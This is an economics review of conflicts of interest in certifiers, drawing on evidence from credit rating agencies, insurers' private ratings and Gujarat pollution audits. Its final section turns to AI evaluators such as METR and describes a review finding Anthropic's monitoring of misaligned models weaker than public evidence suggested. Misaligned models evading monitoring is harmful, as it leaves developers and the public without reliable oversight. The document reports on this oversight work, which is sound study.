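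## Evidence on client power: few clients, repeat business and rival certifiers

The models differ over how much one client's future business matters compared with the public's trust. DeAngelo expected an auditor with many clients to refuse a favour to any one of them, while Frenkel's agency has so few issuers that it will give a false rating to protect its reputation with a single issuer. Both can be right, because the outcome depends on how much of the certifier's income comes from one client and how likely the public is to notice a favour.

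### A rule of thumb for the number of clients

A rough rule of thumb, which is an illustration and not a result from any of the models, puts these two things together. Suppose *K* equal clients share all of a certifier's business. Passing one client's bad product raises the chance of keeping that client by *r*, so the certifier expects to gain *r*/*K* of its business. With probability *d* the public finds out, and the certifier loses a share *s* of all its business. Leniency pays if

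*K* < *r* / (*d* × *s*).

If a favour raises the chance of keeping the client by 50 percentage points (*r* = 0.5) and exposure ruins the certifier (*s* = 1), leniency is profitable with fewer than 5 clients when the chance of exposure is 10%, and with fewer than 50 when it is 1%. If the certifier would lose a quarter of its business when exposed, the thresholds rise to 20 and 200. For DeAngelo's auditor, *r* and *s* are both 1, because the client is certain to leave if refused the favour and exposure is ruinous.

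Clients may also tell one another which certifier is lenient. One favour then raises the chance of keeping all of them, so *K* cancels out and leniency is profitable whenever *r* exceeds *d* × *s*. With the same figures, the chance of exposure would have to be above 50% to keep the certifier strict, however many clients it had.

When clients differ in size, the certifier should favour those that provide more than *d* × *s* / *r* of its business. At a 1% chance of exposure this threshold is 2%, so an agency would be lenient with a bank that provides 4% of the agency's business and strict with one that provides 1%.

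The rule assumes that public trust stays intact until an exposure, but investors in Frenkel's model expect some leniency and pay less for every rated bond from the start. A favour is then worth less to the client, which lowers *r*, but the certifier also has less trust to lose, which lowers *s*, so the threshold could move either way.

### Issuers who bring more business

*Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) covers 7,255 structured finance deals, worth $6,968 billion, that 949 issuers sold between 1999 and 2011. Moody's rated $285 billion of these deals for Banco Santander, at least 4% of everything Moody's rated in the sample. Moody's ten largest issuers accounted for at least 22%. By the rule of thumb, with *r* at 0.5 and *s* at 1, a favour to a client with 4% of the business is profitable as long as the chance of exposure is below 2%.

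He, Qian and Strahan (2012) looked for such favours in the prices investors paid. According to Efing and Hau, the study found that investors demanded higher yields on mortgage securities from issuers with a large market share. Investors would be expected to do this if they suspected that large issuers' ratings were inflated, so the finding suggests that they had some of the foresight that the rule leaves out. But the evidence is indirect, since yields reflect what investors believed and not what the agencies did.

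Efing and Hau measured the ratings themselves by converting each grade into the extra yield that investors normally demanded for it. They averaged this over all the tranches of a deal, so a lower number means a better rating. They compared how different agencies rated deals from the same issuer, so an issuer's skill or general standing cannot explain the results. Issuers split their business between agencies differently. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more business than Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two equal amounts. Efing and Hau also allowed for late payments on the underlying loans, insurance and other protections in each deal.

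Across 1,404 deal-agency pairs, an issuer that brought an agency about four times as much business (one standard deviation more) received a rating 41% better than average, a difference of 4 basis points of yield on an average of 10. If investors took the ratings at face value, the issuer of an average deal of $2.08 billion would save roughly $800,000 a year in interest.

The favours were larger where they were less likely to be exposed. The estimated favour was close to zero on a deal with one tranche, and more than twice as large on a deal with ten tranches as on one with five. In the boom years of 2004 to 2006, the effect was nearly three times its normal size. Efing and Hau also compared how much of a deal each agency required to rank below the AAA tranche. The issuer has to sell this lower-ranked part at higher yields.

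| Agency | All deals | Deals from its largest 10% of clients | Deals from its largest 5% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | 33% | 26% | 25% |
| S&P | 35% | 28% | 27% |
| Fitch | 24% | 20% | 17% |

Better loans do not explain this. In deals rated by Moody's, 1.44% of the loans behind the largest clients' securities were at least 90 days late nine months after the sale, compared with 1.24% for all deals.

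These results fit Frenkel's setting of a few issuers who keep coming back, and Efing and Hau cite Frenkel's model as a reason to expect them. But a client's threat to take its next deal elsewhere would produce the same pattern without any private reputation. The link could also run the other way. If Fitch's method happens to suit one bank's loans, that bank will bring Fitch more deals, and Fitch will appear to favour that bank without actually doing so. The main estimate may also not hold outside Europe, since 620 of the 672 deals behind it were European. Efing and Hau found a similar effect in a much larger sample of 4,337 deals, but about 80% of the observations there lack some of the data on credit risk.

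Other evidence makes an innocent explanation less likely. The US Department of Justice quoted an S&P memorandum of July 2004 that gave "Client Value Managers", the staff managing commercial relationships, a role in discussing rating criteria. Efing and Hau also cite Hau, Langfield and Marques-Ibanez (2013), who found that banks that brought an agency more securitisation business received better ratings on the banks themselves. An agency's model being well suited to a bank's mortgage loans would not explain a better rating for the bank itself.

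*Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) measures the money more directly, using data on payments between issuers and agencies in India. An agency that also earned fees from an issuer for other services rated that issuer's securities 0.3 notches higher, on average, than other agencies did. (A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A−.) The gap grew with the amount of money. Fee-seeking alone is enough to explain this. It is also enough to explain a broader pattern found by Cornaggia and colleagues, whose study of Moody's bond ratings from 1980 to 2010 is described in Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. Classes of securities that brought in more revenue tended to perform worse than equally rated securities of other kinds. From 2000 to 2008, structured finance was Moody's largest source of revenue and the class with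 outsized default rates.

### Long relationships in the corporate bond market

Companies that repeatedly sell corporate bonds are a better test of Frenkel's account than mortgage securities. Mählmann studied 1,263 American non-financial firms that S&P rated between 1986 and 2005. Firms that had been with S&P for 11 years were rated 0.61 notches higher on average than similar firms in their first year, equivalent to one extra notch for about three firms in five. Results were similar when he counted the S&P-rated issues a firm had sold instead of its years as a client.

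Sounder firms may last longer, so Mählmann checked whether long-standing clients deserved their grades. Among firms with similar finances, long-standing clients were no less likely than newer ones to default over the next three, five or seven years, although the estimates are too imprecise to exclude a small difference. At issue, investors demanded a yield about 24 basis points higher from a firm with 11 years at S&P than from an equally rated newcomer. The effect of a long relationship on grades was nearly four times as large among bonds whose yield spreads rose in the six months after the sale, a sign of trouble, as among bonds whose spreads fell.

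S&P may have favoured its old clients, or the clients may have learned over the years which information improves a rating and which to hold back. Mählmann sees no easy way to separate these explanations, but notes that nearly all large American corporate bonds carry ratings from both Moody's and S&P because investors expect two. An issuer that needs S&P's rating cannot threaten to leave, so *r* is close to zero and S&P gains little from a favour. S&P also downgraded the bonds of long-standing clients sooner after issue, as one would expect if the clients had misled it and it later found out. The study therefore shows that long relationships go with inflated ratings, but it is weak evidence that agencies inflate them to build a reputation for leniency.

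Herpfer and Maturana come closer to ruling out the explanation that clients hid bad news. They studied loans whose interest rate rises when an agency downgrades the borrower, so each downgrade costs the client a known sum, with a median of $520,000 a year. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, a downgrade was 26% less likely in any quarter. Agencies were especially reluctant to downgrade clients that could be more profitable for them. The pattern also held among firms hurt by a sharp fall in commodity prices, and those firms could hardly have hidden the damage.

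In this case the agency was protecting a client that would go on paying, the kind that matters in both DeAngelo's and Frenkel's accounts. It already had the client, so it was not lowering its standards to outbid a rival. The agencies' leniency stayed about the same from 2001 to 2016. In a separate test, Herpfer and Maturana found no evidence that it weakened after S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over their mortgage ratings. Either the settlements did not raise the agencies' expected cost of exposure, *d* × *s*, or they raised it too little to outweigh the business at stake.

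### An agency that had to win back its clients

S&P lost its place in a large part of the market for rating commercial mortgage-backed securities for more than a year because of a procedural mistake. Baghai and Becker used this to study how an agency behaves when it needs to recover business. They could compare S&P's rating of a tranche with its competitors' ratings of the same tranche, since most of these deals are rated by several agencies. S&P was no more generous than its competitors before it lost the business, but it was more generous afterwards, particularly on large deals and with important issuers. It then recovered part of its lost business.

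S&P relaxed its standards just when its reputation had suffered, and models in which only the public's opinion counts do not predict this. In the model by Mathis and colleagues, an agency cheats when its reputation is high and rates honestly while rebuilding it. Bouvard and Levy's certifier likewise tries harder when its reputation is weak. Frenkel's model fits the episode better, since an agency that has lost issuers' business can regain it by showing them that it is lenient. S&P may have favoured large deals only because of their large fees, but its favours to important issuers suggest that it was also thinking of their later deals.

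Even so, the issuers did not need to remember anything about S&P, since they could compare the agencies' requirements before hiring anyone. *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation* models this market as an auction in which those requirements are the bids. The issuer picks some of the agencies, pays only those, and builds the deal to satisfy the strictest of them. Suppose three agencies require 20%, 24% and 30% of the pool to be below the AAA tranche, and the issuer wants two ratings. It hires the first two and places 24% below the tranche, and the third agency earns nothing. Each agency therefore has a reason not to be the strictest, even if it will never deal with this issuer again.

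Events in that market followed the logic of the auction. According to Financial Advisor's *Ratings Shopping Imperiled by Move Against S&P* (2014), Wall Street banks began dropping Moody's ratings from commercial mortgage deals in 2013, after Moody's demanded more protection for investors against riskier loans. The SEC later barred S&P from rating one common type of these deals for a year. When S&P returned at the start of 2016, GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies approach a crossroad in CMBS* reported talk among investors that issuers would be eager to use it as an alternative to Moody's. Both the agencies and the issuers denied that issuers were shopping for ratings.

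The studies of bond and loan markets cannot show whether private reputation adds anything to this, because none of them records what an issuer knew about its own product when it received the rating. Detecting a private reputation would require evidence that clients returned more often to an agency because it had passed something they knew to be bad.

In the laboratory game of Keser and colleagues, issuers were more likely to return to an agency that had falsely rated their bad product as good. The issuer had only one agency, so there were no bids to compare, and a false rating was never profitable within a single round. The regression estimates imply that a typical issuer whose last bad product had been rated honestly asked for another rating about 70% of the time when the penalty was low and 67% when it was higher. If the agency had falsely called that product good, the figures were about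 94% and 93%. A false rating therefore raised the chance of keeping the client by about 25 percentage points.

If we take that as *r* and again assume that exposure is ruinous, the threshold in the rule of thumb falls from 5 clients to 2.5 at a 10% chance of exposure, and from 50 to 25 at a 1% chance. This is only a rough guide, since students playing for a few euros may be more or less loyal than banks. Both sides gained from the arrangement. Issuers earned an average of 109 points a round with the low penalty and 105 with the high one, compared with 95 if they never asked for a rating. Agencies earned 78 and 63 points, compared with 10 if nobody hired them. This is the clearest support for Frenkel's claim that a client remembers a favour and rewards it. Fee-seeking without memory cannot explain the result.

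### Whether a rival raises or lowers standards

In the rule of thumb, a rival certifier raises *r*, because a client that dislikes a strict verdict can go elsewhere. Competition may also reduce the future profits that make honesty worthwhile. But a client with a good product could use a rival to prove its quality, and in the theory of multi-homing, standards can rise or fall.

The best-known evidence comes from Fitch's growth into a serious third competitor in corporate ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch's presence grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose, became less correlated with the yields investors demanded, and predicted defaults less well. The last two findings matter most because higher ratings alone could mean that borrowers had become safer.

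The custom of getting two ratings helps explain why a third agency could do this. When there were only two large agencies, a company that wanted both ratings had to accept whatever each decided. Once Fitch was an acceptable substitute, a company could do without one of them. The earlier lack of choice may also partly explain why White found the agencies so tough in the 1980s and 1990s. But the result would also follow without a private reputation if Moody's and S&P feared losing fees, or if competition had left them with less future profit to protect, as Cole and Cooley's argument would suggest. Becker and Milbourn offer several explanations.

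Fitch's market share varied across industries, so its growth may have coincided with other changes. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the evidence and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. This weakens the case that competition corrupted corporate ratings. The evidence is more consistent in structured finance, where Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found that agencies made larger adjustments to their models' results when they faced more competition.

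Insurance ratings show the opposite effect. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) studied S&P's entry into insurer ratings, which A.M. Best had dominated. S&P required more than A.M. Best did for a comparable grade, and the insurers that sought its rating tended to be the better ones within their A.M. Best grade. A sound insurer that shared a grade with weaker ones had a reason to pay for a stricter rating. This fits the part of Bouvard and Levy's model in which owners of good products seek out the more accurate certifier, but it does not fit the idea that certifiers compete simply to please clients.

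An insurer cannot redesign itself to suit an agency, but a bank can resize the tranches of a deal until it gets the grade it wants. A stricter agency therefore helps a good insurer stand out, but mostly reduces how much of a deal a bank can sell as AAA. This difference may explain why a new agency raised standards for insurers while increased competition lowered them for tranched deals, though neither study tested this.

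It also matters whether a client can switch to the rival. Xia (2014), cited by Herpfer and Maturana, found that an agency paid by investors can have a disciplining effect on issuer-paid ratings. An issuer gains nothing by threatening to take its business to such an agency, and investors can check other agencies' ratings against the ones it publishes. In the rule of thumb, such a rival raises the chance of exposure, *d*, and leaves *r* unchanged.

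## Evidence on who sees the verdicts and who pays

An investor-paid rival makes it more likely that somebody notices a false rating. Publishing more of what an agency does should have the same effect, because in Bar-Isaac and Deb's model a certifier can please two opposed audiences only if each sees just the conduct aimed at it. Testing this requires borrowers with both public and private ratings. American life insurers hold many of these borrowers' bonds.

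### Private ratings in insurers' portfolios

A private letter rating is a confidential rating that an agency shares only with the issuer or a small group of investors. American insurance regulators treat it like a public rating when they set the capital an insurer must hold against a bond. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, studied what life insurers did after regulators changed these rules in 2021.

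The old rules sorted bonds into six groups. Bonds rated AAA and A− both carried a basic capital charge of 0.39%, so an insurer could buy the riskier bond, earn more interest and hold no extra capital. The new rules have 20 groups, with a basic charge of 0.16% for AAA and 1.02% for A−. This made a slightly better grade, whether public or private, much more valuable.

The share of life insurers' bonds, by value, that had private letter ratings rose from about 5% at the end of 2020 to 10.4% at the end of 2024. The insurers whose capital charges rose most under the new rules shifted most toward these bonds, especially if they had little spare capital. They bought privately rated bonds even when those bonds were publicly sold, and the new rules did not lead them to buy more privately sold bonds with public ratings. They therefore seem to have wanted the private ratings, not just the extra interest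 on bonds that are hard to trade.

The private ratings were also more generous. Among bonds from the same issuer at the same date, with similar terms, privately rated ones had capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower. Gschossmann and colleagues compare this gap to the difference between about BBB and BB+, which is below investment grade. Charges rise steeply for the lowest ratings, reaching 30%, so a minority of very weak bonds may account for much of the average gap.

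Yields suggest that these ratings were inflated. Privately rated bonds yielded about 95 basis points more than publicly rated bonds with the same grade, roughly the usual gap between BBB and BB. But when the same issuer had both kinds of bonds, their yields were not significantly different, so investors apparently thought them equally risky even though the private rating was better. After correcting for the inflation, Gschossmann and colleagues find that about half of the apparent improvement in insurers' portfolios after the reform disappears.

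The insurers knew about the extra risk, since they earned extra interest for it, but the regulators, who protect policyholders, underestimated it. This fits Cole and Cooley's account, in which some investors want a flattering label because a rule rewards it. A private letter rating is close to a pure regulatory licence, and few people who did not benefit from a high grade could check it. From 2022 the regulators required a report explaining each private rating, but they did not enforce this until the end of 2024.

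Secrecy may not explain the whole gap, because different agencies dominate the two markets. S&P, Moody's and Fitch issue most public ratings, while smaller agencies, mainly KBRA, DBRS Morningstar and Egan-Jones, issue most private ones. In 2024 the insurance regulators found that private ratings differed more from their own assessments when the agency was small, but they withdrew the study after a dispute among the agencies. In 2025 the US Senate Banking Committee asked Egan-Jones about its methods, citing reports that about 20 analysts had rated more than 3,000 private credit investments. Comparing public and private ratings by the same agency would show more clearly how much secrecy contributes.

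### When trading exposes a mistake

Outsiders can compare a public rating with the market's opinion of the same borrower. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) models how this disciplines an agency. The agency decides how much research to do and then publishes its rating. People then trade credit default swaps, contracts that pay the buyer if a borrower defaults. A speculator can do her own research and buy swaps if she thinks the bond is weak. Other people trade for unrelated reasons, so the price reveals only part of what she knows. After the borrower repays or defaults, investors judge the agency by both the trading and the outcome.

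Suppose half of all bonds are sound and default 20% of the time, while the rest are weak and default 60% of the time. Investors think there is a 50% chance that a rating agency is always right and a 50% chance that it is right 80% of the time. If a highly rated bond defaults and nobody has traded on it, the agency's reputation falls only from 50% to 42%, because sound bonds default too.

Now suppose a speculator's research is right 90% of the time. If trading reveals that she bought protection before the default, the agency's reputation falls to 14%. If it reveals that she sold protection, the default looks like bad luck and the agency's reputation rises slightly, to 54%. Even if other trades hide hers half the time, giving a high rating to a weak bond instead of a sound one lowers the agency's reputation by 15 points on average, compared with 4 points without trading.

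The agency therefore does more research when trading is better informed. Accurate ratings, in turn, lead the speculator to do less research, because they leave fewer mistakes to profit from. Piccolo and Shapiro conclude that heavier penalties for bad ratings are partly self-defeating, because they make the agency more careful and so weaken the market's own checks. When trading is thin, as in a crisis, the speculator and the agency both do less research, although good information is most valuable then.

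Penalties have also been hard to impose. The Dodd-Frank Act raised the agencies' legal liability, but when the SEC first tried to apply the new liability rule, the agencies withdrew their ratings from asset-backed securities and that market froze. The SEC then postponed the rule indefinitely.

Piccolo and Shapiro cite three studies that fit their account. Badoer and Demiroglu found that downgrades predicted defaults better after the details of American corporate bond trades became public. In India, Gopalan, Gopalan and Koharki found that unlisted companies received higher ratings than listed ones, and that those ratings were less informative about later defaults. Fong and colleagues found that ratings became less accurate when mergers reduced the number of stock analysts. The last study is probably the most persuasive, because the mergers probably had little to do with the quality of the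 companies being rated. All three suggest that outside information improves ratings, though only the first is about credit trading.

Market discipline can do little to keep private letter ratings accurate, because traders who have never seen a rating cannot show that the agency was wrong, even if they know that the borrower is weak.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay a certifier comes from audits of factory pollution. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, covering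 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

The formal rules were strict. Auditors needed recertification every two years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

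The researchers put a randomly chosen half of the plants under new rules:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges took new measurements to check a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched these back-checks, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

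Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard, and many of these fell just below the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by 80%. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully under the new ones. Leniency therefore seems to have been mostly a response to the terms of the work, as with the opportunistic agency in Mathis and colleagues' model, rather than a fixed trait of certain auditors.

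About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely, made the largest cuts.

Duflo and colleagues write that the old system gave an audit firm a reason to build "a reputation for leniency", so that the same plant or another would hire it. This is Frenkel's mechanism, though Frenkel's argument would lead us to expect less of it in a market with hundreds of clients. The rule of thumb for the number of clients suggests why it could survive there. If a favour raises the chance of keeping a client by 50 percentage points, an auditor with 15 equal clients gains from leniency whenever the chance of exposure is below about 3%, even if exposure would lose it all of them. The regulator thought the audits unreliable and hardly reviewed them, so the real chance was probably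 lower. Plants may also have told one another which auditors were lenient. The three-year limit did not prevent this, because an auditor who had to leave one plant could be just as lenient with the next.

The researchers changed everything at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked its readings. Back-checks alone would do little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor. Even assignment and checks together could fail if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy improved reports further in the second year.

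Copying the scheme for credit ratings would be difficult. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a plant's emissions again within two weeks, but a rating is a forecast that may take years to test. Money raised for the study also paid the auditors, so the experiment left open who would fund a permanent scheme.

### Someone else chooses the agency

Several arrangements for ratings change one or more of the same things: who chooses the agency, who pays it and who sees its work.

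| Arrangement | Who chooses the agency | Who pays | Who sees the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer-pays | The issuer | The issuer | Everyone, if the issuer accepts the rating |
| Platform-pays | A central platform | The issuer, through the platform | Everyone |
| Dodd-Frank board | A board, for the first rating only | The issuer | Everyone |
| Investor-pays | Investors | Investors | Subscribers |
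| Unsolicited rating | The agency itself | Nobody | Everyone |

Mathis and colleagues propose a platform-pays system, in which the issuer would pay a central body, such as an exchange or clearing house, that would choose and pay the agency. The agency would earn the same fee whatever it found and have no commercial dealings with the issuer. This resembles the first two changes in Gujarat and would remove the reward for a private reputation.

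The Dodd-Frank Act included a narrower plan for structured finance. As Jeon and Lovo describe it, an issuer would have to ask a board set up by the SEC for its initial rating. The board would choose the agency, and the issuer would still pay. Congress told the SEC to study the plan and adopt it unless it found something better. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never set up the board, so banks could still drop Moody's from their commercial mortgage deals in 2013, when the agency demanded more protection for investors.

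Even with a board, issuers could have shopped for further ratings after the first one. Jeon and Lovo think a board would help smaller agencies, which could build a record without first winning over issuers, but they warn that its criteria would need careful design. An agency that gets work regardless of its performance has no reason to please the issuer or to do good research. The Gujarat scheme dealt with the second problem by checking the auditors' work. A board could favour agencies with accurate records, but in 2006 that rule would have rewarded the agencies that had rated the most mortgage securities AAA, because few of those securities had yet failed.

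### Investors pay

An investor-paid agency can improve the ratings of an issuer-paid agency by covering the same companies. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones, which investors paid, began to cover the same companies. Xia attributes the change to S&P's greater concern for its reputation. According to a summary of the study, CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating* (2014), the sample covered 588 companies and S&P's ratings became three times as responsive. S&P seems to have reacted only where Egan-Jones gave a lower rating than its own, so it was probably not just copying Egan-Jones.

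Investors also demanded higher yields when the issuer-paid rating was more favourable than the investor-paid one, according to *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James, 2019). Companies may respond to investor-paid ratings too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company, and that S&P coverage had no such effect.

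A second agency can be a useful check on another even if its own ratings are no more accurate, provided the two make different mistakes. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, the investor-paid agency. Fitch's ratings were less strict than Egan-Jones's and either about as accurate or less accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often but also reversed them more often.

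It is doubtful that an investor-paid agency can support itself. *Alternatives for issuer-paid credit rating agencies* (Bongaerts 2014) models competition between issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies. It finds that investor-paid agencies face three sources of free-riding, and can thrive and counter rating inflation only under a narrow range of conditions. In the later model of *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts 2019), their ratings are more accurate but still do not dominate the market. Their presence lowers welfare because two agencies pay to find out much the same thing, even though the model lets issuer-paid agencies respond to the new rival. Xia's finding that S&P improved therefore does not by itself show that the extra ratings were worth their cost.

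Investors can also want biased ratings, since those who already own a bond gain if its rating rises. The SEC punished Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it did not know its clients' investment positions. *Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2020) reports that, in an experiment prompted by that case, investor-paid raters were likely to favour their clients' positions. The bias was weaker when the rated company had sophisticated investors who could be expected to examine the rating. The researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), adds that the results held for both safer and riskier companies.

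Capital rules give investors a further reason to want a generous rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which would help investors who wanted more interest without holding more capital. The private ratings in insurers' portfolios suggest the same motive. An investor-paid agency may therefore be a good check on S&P when it publishes a lower rating, but still be lenient when its clients need a higher one.

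### Ratings that nobody ordered

Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013), in *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings*, cite an estimate that 20% to 30% of the ratings given to international issuers between 2000 and 2005 were unsolicited. Unsolicited ratings are lower on average than ratings that issuers pay for.

The best-known complaint comes from the German insurer Hannover Re. Its former finance chief recalled a Moody's official telling him in 1998 that paying for a rating "could have a positive impact" on the grade. Hannover Re refused, and within weeks Moody's published a rating one notch below S&P's. Moody's lowered the rating twice over the next two years while still trying to sell its services to the company. In March 2003 it cut Hannover Re's debt to junk status, and the share price fell 10%. S&P and A.M. Best, which Hannover Re did pay, continued to rate it highly.

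A rating agency can charge more when issuers fear that refusing to pay will bring them a poor rating. Suppose a bond sells for $100 with a good rating, $95 with none and $85 with a poor one. If the agency publishes no rating for issuers that refuse to pay, a good rating is worth at most $5 to the issuer. If it will publish a poor rating instead, the good one is worth up to $15.

In Fulghieri and colleagues' model, the threat to publish a poor rating is believable because doing so raises the agency's standing with investors. But the higher fee that the threat allows also makes a false good rating more tempting, since in the example that rating can also bring in $15 instead of $5. Standards rise if the threat adds little to fees. If it adds a lot, standards fall, more weak firms get financing, and sound firms pay more to borrow.

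A low average for unsolicited ratings does not prove extortion. In the model, issuers have bought every good rating, so unsolicited ratings are low because the firms that receive them are weak. Fulghieri and colleagues describe a way to test for extortion. If agencies punish issuers that refuse to pay, these issuers should later do better than paying issuers with the same grade. An individual issuer may not need that test, because it knows more about its own finances than investors do. If so, an agency could gain a reputation among issuers for punishing non-payers, while investors took the same low ratings as evidence of rigour.

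### What the buyer wants to know

Changing who pays may also change what a rating measures. *Motivational and informational financial ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2025) models a company whose value depends on its underlying quality and on the effort of an insider, such as a founder who may have to sell their stake early. A rating agency has information about both and decides how much weight to give each in a single rating. It can sell the rating to the company or to an investor who trades the shares.

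The investor wants the rating to reflect only quality. She can already work out how much effort the insider will make, so a rating that also reflected effort would be a less precise guide to quality. The insider wants the rating to reflect effort too, because if the market price reflects his work, he has a reason to keep working even though he may sell, and the company is worth more. The rating still has to contain some information about quality, or investors would ignore it.

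Ratings sold to investors are therefore more informative in the model but lead to less effort and lower output. Chaigneau and Sahuguet apply the idea to environmental and social ratings, which investors buy. Such a rating may show how exposed a company is to climate risk without giving its managers any reason to reduce the harm it does. The Gujarat audits measured what plants could control, and plants cut their pollution once the measurements became reliable.

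The agency in this model never lies, so the result has to be weighed against the rating inflation that issuer-pays can cause. The result also complicates Piccolo and Shapiro's case for active markets. Active trading exposes errors in published ratings but also makes private information more profitable to trade on. In Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model, when the market is active enough, the agency prefers to sell its rating to the investor, and the public never sees it.

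## AI evaluators: who pays them, who picks them and who sees their findings

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, increasingly let outsiders test those models or check their safety claims. Some of these AI evaluators rely on donations, some on public funding and some on fees from the developers. Whoever pays, the developer usually picks the evaluators, because only it can grant access to an unreleased model. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding outside evaluation while doubts remained about the science and the evaluators' independence.

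### METR

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI systems can do on their own and whether their developers could lose control of them. Its money comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the EU. METR has not accepted money from AI companies. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

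Developers give METR free use of their models, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, once named this as a conflicting incentive. At that time METR was also open to donations from employees of AI companies, other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Some remote ties remain, since METR's donors include individuals at Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic.

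METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, none of which had to invite it. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames. If a developer abandoned a model after a bad test, outsiders might never hear of it, just as investors never heard of the indicative ratings that issuers turned down.

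### The examples Anthropic left out

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks its models pose and keeps a fuller internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of its safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

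This judgement rested partly on examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review have to trust three METR employees about how much weaker.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed only minor wording and some points of method. But METR worked from the internal report alone, so it could not check the report against anything else.

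The terms had already changed by the time the review appeared. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic gave up its veto over their conclusions. Anthropic can still redact non-public information, but METR is allowed to say when it has done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

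Anthropic used this right at once. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

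In an earlier case, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions and said that none affected the conclusions.

| METR's work | What METR saw | Developer's power over the text | What METR had to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | The model, some of its reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | Approval | Checklist details, longer extracts of reasoning, background on an interim report |
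| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Research speed-up, November 2026 | The internal risk report and extensive other private data | Redaction, which METR may disclose | Most of the evidence it found most informative |

The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence. Anthropic removed nothing when it had a veto, because METR had seen little, and removed a great deal after giving up the veto, because METR had seen much more. It matters more whether the evaluator may tell readers that something is missing and whether the missing material supports or weakens the report's conclusions.

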